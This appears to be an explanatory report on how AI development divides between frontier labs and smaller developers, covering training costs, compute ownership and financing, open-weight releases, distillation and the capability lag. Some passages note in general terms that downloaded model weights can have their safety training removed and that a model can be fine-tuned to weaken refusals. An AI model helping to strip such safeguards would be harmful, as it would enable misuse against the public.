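# How AI development is divided between central labs and smaller developers

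## Who builds advanced AI and which decisions are divided

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and code, analyse images or carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models. Thousands of other organisations use models from these companies and a few close followers. Startups build products on them, research groups study and adapt them, and some universities and volunteer groups train their own, usually much smaller models.

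Dividing this work also divides authority. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can choose who uses it, watch for abuse and shut it down. If it publishes the model for download instead, most of those decisions pass to the people who download it.

### From training data to a product

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, software adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The finished weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run and change the model.

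Training an AI model uses computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which different rules apply to a model or its developer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, which different developers sometimes carry out. Developers and data workers first gather and clean the training material, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Few organisations can pay for this step at the largest scale. The review estimates that developing a leading system from scratch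 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the all-in cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

The base model then goes through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for instance, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. The company that trained the model does the first round, during which it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Others can do later rounds, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost, if they have the weights or the original developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Distillation is a related method in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It needs only those outputs, so it can work even when the stronger model's weights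 are secret.

Running a trained model, called inference, also takes compute. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, a large model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. Anyone may download it, but an ordinary laptop cannot hold it. In practice, such models are run by their developers, cloud companies, independent hosts that rent out access, or organisations with their own servers.

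The last stage is building a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content. A company can build a product without training the model itself. Its software can use a channel called an API to send requests to a model hosted by its developer or a cloud company. A shop's customer-service chatbot may consist of a few instructions and an API connection. After launch, developers gather feedback and correct problems, and a correction to a hosted model reaches every user at once.

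A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model fairly strictly, as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Companies and newspapers often loosely call such models "open source", although most of these releases leave out the training data and training code that another developer would need to rebuild the model.

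### The kinds of developer

A central lab, also called a "frontier lab", is one of the few companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, for example, pre-trains and fine-tunes its own models, sells access to them through an API, and builds products on them. It does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Central labs do sometimes publish weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss.

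Second-tier labs also have substantial funding and train large models from scratch, but they trail the central labs by some months. One example is Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup behind the Kimi models, which released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open model by number of parameters.

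Smaller developers cannot pay for the largest training runs, so they train specialised models, build on other companies' models or work together. Midjourney trains its own models for the narrower task of generating images and offers them through its own application. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, builds on models from other companies. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists Harvey among the firms that have adopted Kimi. In community projects, volunteers or several institutions build a model with no single company in control. A current example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that the most open models tend to be smaller ones of this type, led by universities, governments or groups with social goals, and cites the multilingual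 model BLOOM.

The makers of large Chinese open-weight models are hard to classify as either central labs or smaller developers. They are clearly not small. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and DeepSeek has a reported valuation of $74 billion. Their models also come close to the best. *Open-weight models*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models lagged the strongest closed ones by four months on average.

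Their resources are far smaller than a central lab's, however. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, more than Moonshot raised in most of the year. The gap in revenue is wider still. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites estimates of annualised revenue by the research firm Rhodium Group: $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot and $500 million for DeepSeek. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Because Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the model on their own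 machines.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over distribution. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and listed the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where competing hosts sell access to models. By 15 September, 26 rivals were offering the same model there, eight of them at a lower price. Z.ai's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model grew. These figures come from an Epoch AI report, cited by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. A company in this position still decides what the world's other developers have to work with, much as a central lab does, even though rivals handle most of the traffic to its model.

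These developers also differ in how they are funded. Alibaba and ByteDance are technology giants that can fund their AI work from other businesses. Moonshot is a startup, though Liu (2026) notes in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that Alibaba backs it. "Second-tier lab" is an imperfect label for these developers but the best available, as long as it refers to how far they are behind the leading labs and does not suggest that their decisions have small effects.

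### Who decides what

Someone has to decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, who gets access, who may modify it and which safeguards apply. Safeguards are measures against misuse or failure, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Who makes these decisions and who answers for harm depends mainly on how the developer offers the model. The developer can keep the model internal for its own staff, grant vetted access to organisations or people it has approved, sell access to the public through an API, or publish the weights. Laws may limit the choice at any point.

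| Decision | Internal use only | Vetted access | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer for the original model; anyone with enough compute for further training |
| Whether to release | Developer, which can reconsider at any time | Developer, which can widen or withdraw access | Developer, which can withdraw the service | Developer, once; it cannot recall the weights |
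| Who gets access | Developer, among its own staff | Developer, which approves each user | Developer and cloud partners set terms; customers who accept them get in | Anyone who can download the files; each host chooses its own customers |
| Who may modify | Developer | Developer, plus approved users if it offers them fine-tuning | Developer, plus customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with the skill and hardware; the licence may set conditions |
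| Which safeguards apply | Developer | Developer; approved users can add their own | Developer; companies that build products can add their own | Developer sets the starting point; hosts and users keep, add or remove |
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the developer | Developer and approved user, depending on contract and law | Developer, product company and user, depending on contract and law | Unsettled among developer, modifier, host and user |

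The largest difference in developer control is between a public API and open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Toby Shevlane with the idea of "structured access", in which a developer provides a model through an interface it controls, so it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that depend on such an interface, including identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. None of these measures applies to downloaded copies. Those copies keep only the safeguards the developer built into the weights, and users can train much of that away. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and earns money from open-weight models, which makes its candour about these limits more credible.

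In practice, the division is less clean than in the table. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override a closed model's safety training through a fine-tuning API, and that the company behind an API sees little of what its customers do with the answers. Most people lack the compute and expertise to modify the largest open models, but this offers limited protection because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. Hosting sites can delete such copies, which stops casual users, but determined users can still find the files elsewhere.

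Control over an interface also gives a company power over its competitors. Konwinski, who wants a publicly supported research commons as a counterweight to the central labs, cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its model's answers when a customer appeared to be using them to train a rival system. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski's more basic objection is that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The complaint has force, since Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome and the affected customers had no way of knowing. Still, Anthropic could reverse its decision within weeks of the criticism, whereas a developer that regrets publishing weights cannot recall them.

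A single model can move through several of these arrangements in a short time. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, and Z.ai then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights on 28 August, after two additional weeks of safety evaluation, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Until that day, Z.ai could have stopped or reversed the release at any step.

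Licences leave the publisher of a model some legal influence. GLM-5.3's licence permits local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Kimi K3's licence has stricter commercial terms, requiring any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It is uncertain whether such terms are enforceable because, as 张 notes, the law has not settled who, if anyone, owns the copyright in model weights. At best, a licence can bind a large cloud company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to deter someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime.

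Responsibility for harm is the least settled matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Suppose a lab publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it and accidentally weakens its refusals, a third hosts the result, and a customer of a fourth uses it to do damage. The lab made the damage possible but could not see or stop it. The other companies could have acted but may not have known that the model's refusals were weakened.

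## Why the largest training runs are concentrated in a few labs

AI companies spend heavily on training because larger runs have so far produced better models in a fairly predictable way. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws. When they train a series of models, each with more parameters and more text than the last, the models' errors in predicting the next piece of text fall along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by a roughly constant percentage. So if one such reduction takes $10 million of compute, the next takes $100 million, and the one after that $1 billion.

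Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". His claim goes further than the curves, which measure prediction error. It is harder to forecast how much a given drop in error will improve a model's programming or medical advice. Companies have nevertheless trusted the trend enough to keep enlarging their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

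### What one large run costs

A rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, often parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters are included in the calculation.

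How long this takes depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for comparing chips. The peak is half that, or about 10¹⁵, in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers have often used for training. Chips also sit idle until data arrives, so 40% of the peak is a realistic speed. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A lab with 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days, while a research group with 100 would need 79 years.

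At $2–3 an hour, a reasonable range for renting an H100, the run costs $140–210 million. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, and that three-year contracts cost about $1.30 an hour by August 2025. At that price, the run would cost $90 million. Prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

The largest training run whose size is publicly known produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, it would take 350 million chip-hours and cost between $700 million and $1.05 billion. Other labs have probably trained larger models since, but they rarely publish the figures. If the trend continued for one year, a run would be five times the size of Grok 4's and would cost $3.5–5.2 billion at unchanged prices.

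These sums cover one successful run and leave out most of what a lab spends to develop a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute and the rest on staff, data and other expenses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, in which researchers test ideas and settings before committing to a large run. Some runs also fail and have to start again. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s for research, enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 16 days.

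A rich newcomer could rent enough chips for one very large training run and still not know how to set it up, because labs learn that through years of experiments. Some of this knowledge reaches outsiders through papers, published models and staff who change jobs, so followers spend less than the leader.

Research and training are fixed costs, the same whether a model attracts a thousand users or a billion. OpenAI has around one billion users, so its research bill for 2025 comes to about $19 per user. A developer with one million users would have to recover $19,000 from each to pay for the same programme. The cost of running a model grows with use, because every answer requires more compute, and OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. But the fixed half is large enough to favour developers that already have the most customers, and it recurs with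 every new generation of models.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most of the world's AI chips belong to cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It bases this on chipmakers' revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates, and converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds. This conversion is crude because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task. The data also leave out some owners, as well as chips smuggled into China.

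The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published more careful estimates for the same five. The last column below shows the September estimates as shares of the May estimate of the world total, 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

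| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

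The five developers' combined share is about 38%. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install after the maker sells them. The figure of 16 million assumes a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' share would be about half.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the number of chips this implies nearly matches a separate estimate based on its cloud spending. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity Anthropic had. OpenAI had a reason to make that number look small, yet Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's, suggests an even smaller one. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their compute goes to their AI labs,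 so Epoch AI had to guess from scattered remarks by executives and analysts. The September data does not include Chinese developers.

The remaining compute is already in use, so it isn't free for smaller developers to take. Much of it is used to recommend posts and advertisements on social media, and some is used for image generation, robotics and biology. Second-tier labs and companies that host open-weight models also use part of it. A very large training run also needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and few owners have that many free at once. Pooled training projects try to solve this problem by linking machines in different places.

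### Rented chips and borrowed money

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Many of these suppliers also invest in the labs or compete with them. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon had invested around $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026, a stake worth about $74 billion on paper, and has since added $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services within a decade. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models. SpaceXAI, another competitor, has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

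Suppliers also help the labs borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips without paying for them upfront. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt up to an agreed limit. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Part of that gap exists because the lenders with Broadcom's support are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to the rent on five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic with another $15.2 billion of debt.

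A smaller developer is unlikely to find a supplier willing to guarantee its debts on this scale. But the arrangement also creates obligations for Anthropic that continue even if demand falls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to billions of dollars of cloud spending, while its customers can leave at any time.

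Published totals for these obligations vary. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, bases the figure in the title on the company's October stock-market filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as showing compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Both totals far exceed the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised. The filing also includes plans for Anthropic's own data centres, which would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from.

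Venture capital is concentrated too. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture money committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Investors expect the two companies to earn large profits, and strong, cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3 make those profits less certain. But after a similar warning in early 2025 that DeepSeek might ruin funds that had bet everything on the leading labs, the labs' revenue grew faster than before. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Revenue on that scale attracts more investment and credit, which pays for more compute.

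### How far the concentration can go

Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grows threefold. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
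| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

At these growth rates, the share doubles in about two and a half years. Before the end of the sixth year, the two companies would need more chips than exist, so one of the rates has to change by then. Epoch AI itself calls the exercise naive, and two years of growth at one company are weak evidence for a five-year trend.

Newer figures still suggest that the largest labs' share of the world's compute is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total compute settled into growing 2.5-fold a year and the two labs' compute kept quadrupling, they would reach 80% of the total in three years instead of five. Spending is an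 imperfect guide to compute, though, because chips become more efficient and rental prices change.

Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories and data centres expand. Epoch AI calculates that growing compute fourfold a year from then on would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. The big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that it would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

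In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's loans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had provided almost $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that a lab can borrow tens of billions of dollars, but much weaker evidence that it could raise the trillions a year that continued fourfold growth would soon require. Builders also need sites with permits and large power connections, which are scarce and cannot be bought at short notice.

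Shortages may come before those limits do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the world's capacity to generate AI output grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The two growth rates are hard to compare exactly, but the rise in rental prices is consistent with them. A shortage hurts smaller developers in particular because many rent computing power by the hour, without a long-term contract to protect them from higher prices.

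### Scaling, regulation and falling costs

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei argued that AI concentrates power "for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation", chiefly the scaling laws (reported in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He was replying to some critics of AI regulation, who argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies by burdening everyone else. He said open-weight models help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He added that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading labs and exempt smaller companies. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since its opponents accuse it of seeking rules that would protect its lead.

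Training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, while chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective, so the price of a leading run rises almost fourfold a year. That increase explains why few companies can keep paying for such runs, even without legal restrictions.

The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance, however, is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a given level drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Training costs may not fall as fast, but they do fall as chips and training methods improve, and developers can also distil stronger models. The best open-weight models trail those of the central labs by only a few months, though their makers spend far less.

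Scaling gives a few labs a lasting lead, but falling costs prevent them from keeping any particular capability to themselves for long. Which trend matters more depends on the use. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot needs a certain level of ability, which many suppliers can soon provide. A bank defending itself against hackers may need a model at least as good as the attackers', so a lead of a few months has real value to the bank.

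Amodei (2026) pointed out in a July post, *Our position on open-weights models*, that open-weights models cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. When everyone can have the same weights, the advantage goes to those who can run the most copies. Amodei identifies them as roughly the leading labs, "plus maybe hardware providers". Judging by the ownership figures, the cloud companies probably belong first on that list, because they rent the labs most of their chips.

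Regulation adds to the concentration, though scaling would have produced it anyway. US export controls restrict which AI chips Nvidia and AMD may sell to Chinese companies, and both have designed less powerful versions to comply. Whatever their merits for national security, the controls hold back some of the central labs' most serious challengers, because the second-tier labs that come closest to the leaders are in China.

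## How capabilities reach smaller developers, and how long it takes

Abilities that begin in a central lab usually appear in other developers' models within a year. This happens partly because training gets cheaper. Developers also copy published research, hire people from rival labs, build on released weights and train on the outputs of stronger models. Most do several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

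### Cheaper training, published research and staff who move

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) combines two growth rates from earlier research. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, and better training methods cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 2.8. Together, these reduce the cost of training by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Matching the result of a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million after one year, $6.5 million after two and $1.7 million after three.

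The leading labs get the same savings, and sometimes larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the network design behind most language models.

A shortage of chips gives smaller developers a reason to find more efficient methods of their own. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs to generate text, and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. But testing such ideas takes a lot of compute, which the central labs have more of, and they can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer, scaling laws and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem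 at length before answering. Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer labs will innovate more than richer ones.

Copying is easier than inventing, partly because a rival's success shows that an idea is worth pursuing. Within seven months, an academic team built its own version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The team knew only the outline of the design, but its version scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several labs released their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 needed, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

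A follower that could copy a leader's model perfectly would still be behind, because it has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps making progress. Followers also have to learn a great deal for themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy a complete training method.

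Staff who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others move to the central labs from smaller organisations, especially universities. Hiring therefore spreads knowledge without clearly favouring smaller developers.

Cheaper chips and published methods have the same limitation, because the leaders can use them too. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A discovery that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves that ratio unchanged. To narrow the gap, smaller developers need something that helps them much more than it helps the leaders.

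### Released weights

Downloading a model's weights is the fastest way for a smaller developer to gain its capabilities. A startup that downloads GLM-5.3 gets the results of Z.ai's pre-training and experiments the same day. Smaller open-weight models reach even more developers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading models within a year.

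This route exists only while somebody with a large budget is willing to publish, and companies often change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 essay that open AI was the way forward, but Meta later moved towards closed models. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu began publishing weights after the success of DeepSeek's R1. A few decisions like these could lengthen or shorten the lag for thousands of smaller developers.

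### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the weaker one the student. The process usually has five steps:

1. The developer picks a student, normally a model that has already gone through pre-training.
2. It collects questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve, such as mathematics or programming.
3. It sends them to the teacher, which writes full answers, often with the reasoning behind them.
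4. It throws out bad answers. Software can do much of this where there is a known solution or a program to test.
5. It fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model often see only the text, although the probabilities carry more information. Training on text alone is less efficient but still works well.

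Training a student model costs less because the teacher's developer has already paid to find good solutions. A model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error may need many attempts to find one good solution, and often learns only whether its final answer was right. A student is given the solution and gets feedback on every token.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Training usually takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so one pass over the examples would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 14 billion parameters. This would take around 230 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $500–700. Generating the examples with R1 takes a similar number of operations.

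Those few hundred dollars cover only the distillation, which is cheap for a developer that can use somebody else's base model and teacher. Epoch AI estimates that training the base model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 5,000 times as much compute as the distillation. Training R1, the teacher, took even more.

The students did well, but their scores fell as they got smaller:

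| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

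The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but scores little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can store fewer facts, and no number of worked examples fully makes up for that. A single test can therefore make distillation look far more effective than it is.

Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed severalfold across many tasks, though the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed. Another hint is that people who compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, although the mini version does noticeably worse on some tests.

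Distillation alone is typically not enough for a model to perform well on long tasks such as operating a computer. The model also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in practice environments that the developer has to build. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a central lab can slow its followers by keeping its best model private.

### The dispute over distillation

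To distil a closed model, a developer buys access like any other customer, sends many questions and keeps the answers. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, they would total about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

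On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3, as reported in Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5 and the alleged method as large-scale distillation. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026), though Nvidia has an interest in fewer restrictions on its sales.

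China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). This claim about the whole industry does not settle whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic can see customers' questions and may be able to trace suspicious accounts, but it cannot see what Moonshot did with the answers. Moonshot knows, but if it did train on them, it would have little to gain from admitting it. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and both governments want their own country's companies to win.

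Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that developers are prohibited from using GPT or Claude outputs to train other models in this way. They may learn from Kimi's open weights, and Sequoia gives the example of Inkling, a model from a Western lab that did so. An American startup that trains on Claude's answers breaks its contract, but it can lawfully train on a Chinese model that may have learned some of the same things. Sequoia would like American labs to offer a legal way to train on their models' outputs. As a venture capital firm, it has an interest in this, since many startups would benefit.

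Distillation, which officials and headlines call theft, is very different from stealing a model's weights. A developer who distills a model gets a set of its answers rather than the whole model, and still needs a good base model and the skill to use them. Where distillation breaches a contract, the matter is between the lab and its customer, and the contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country that may have used false names. Labs have more practical defences, such as blocking accounts. Anthropic also briefly had a more drastic policy of silently degrading answers for suspected rivals.

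Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Some researchers look for signs of distillation by comparing the words that different models overuse. On that evidence, DeepSeek may have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. But text from AI models is now all over the internet, so one model can pick up another's habits by accident. Some people have also suggested that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

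The history of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, so Z.ai had little opportunity to copy its answers. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, so they had no reason to flatter a competitor's research, but they did have reason to stress the danger of its model. Z.ai could still have learned from other strong models that were sold to the public.

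### How far open-weight models lag behind

To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model and check how long ago a closed model first matched it. Epoch AI has done this twice for general ability, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used a cybersecurity version of that index to measure the lag in hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another analysis from 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep off the internet.

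| Measurement | What it covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
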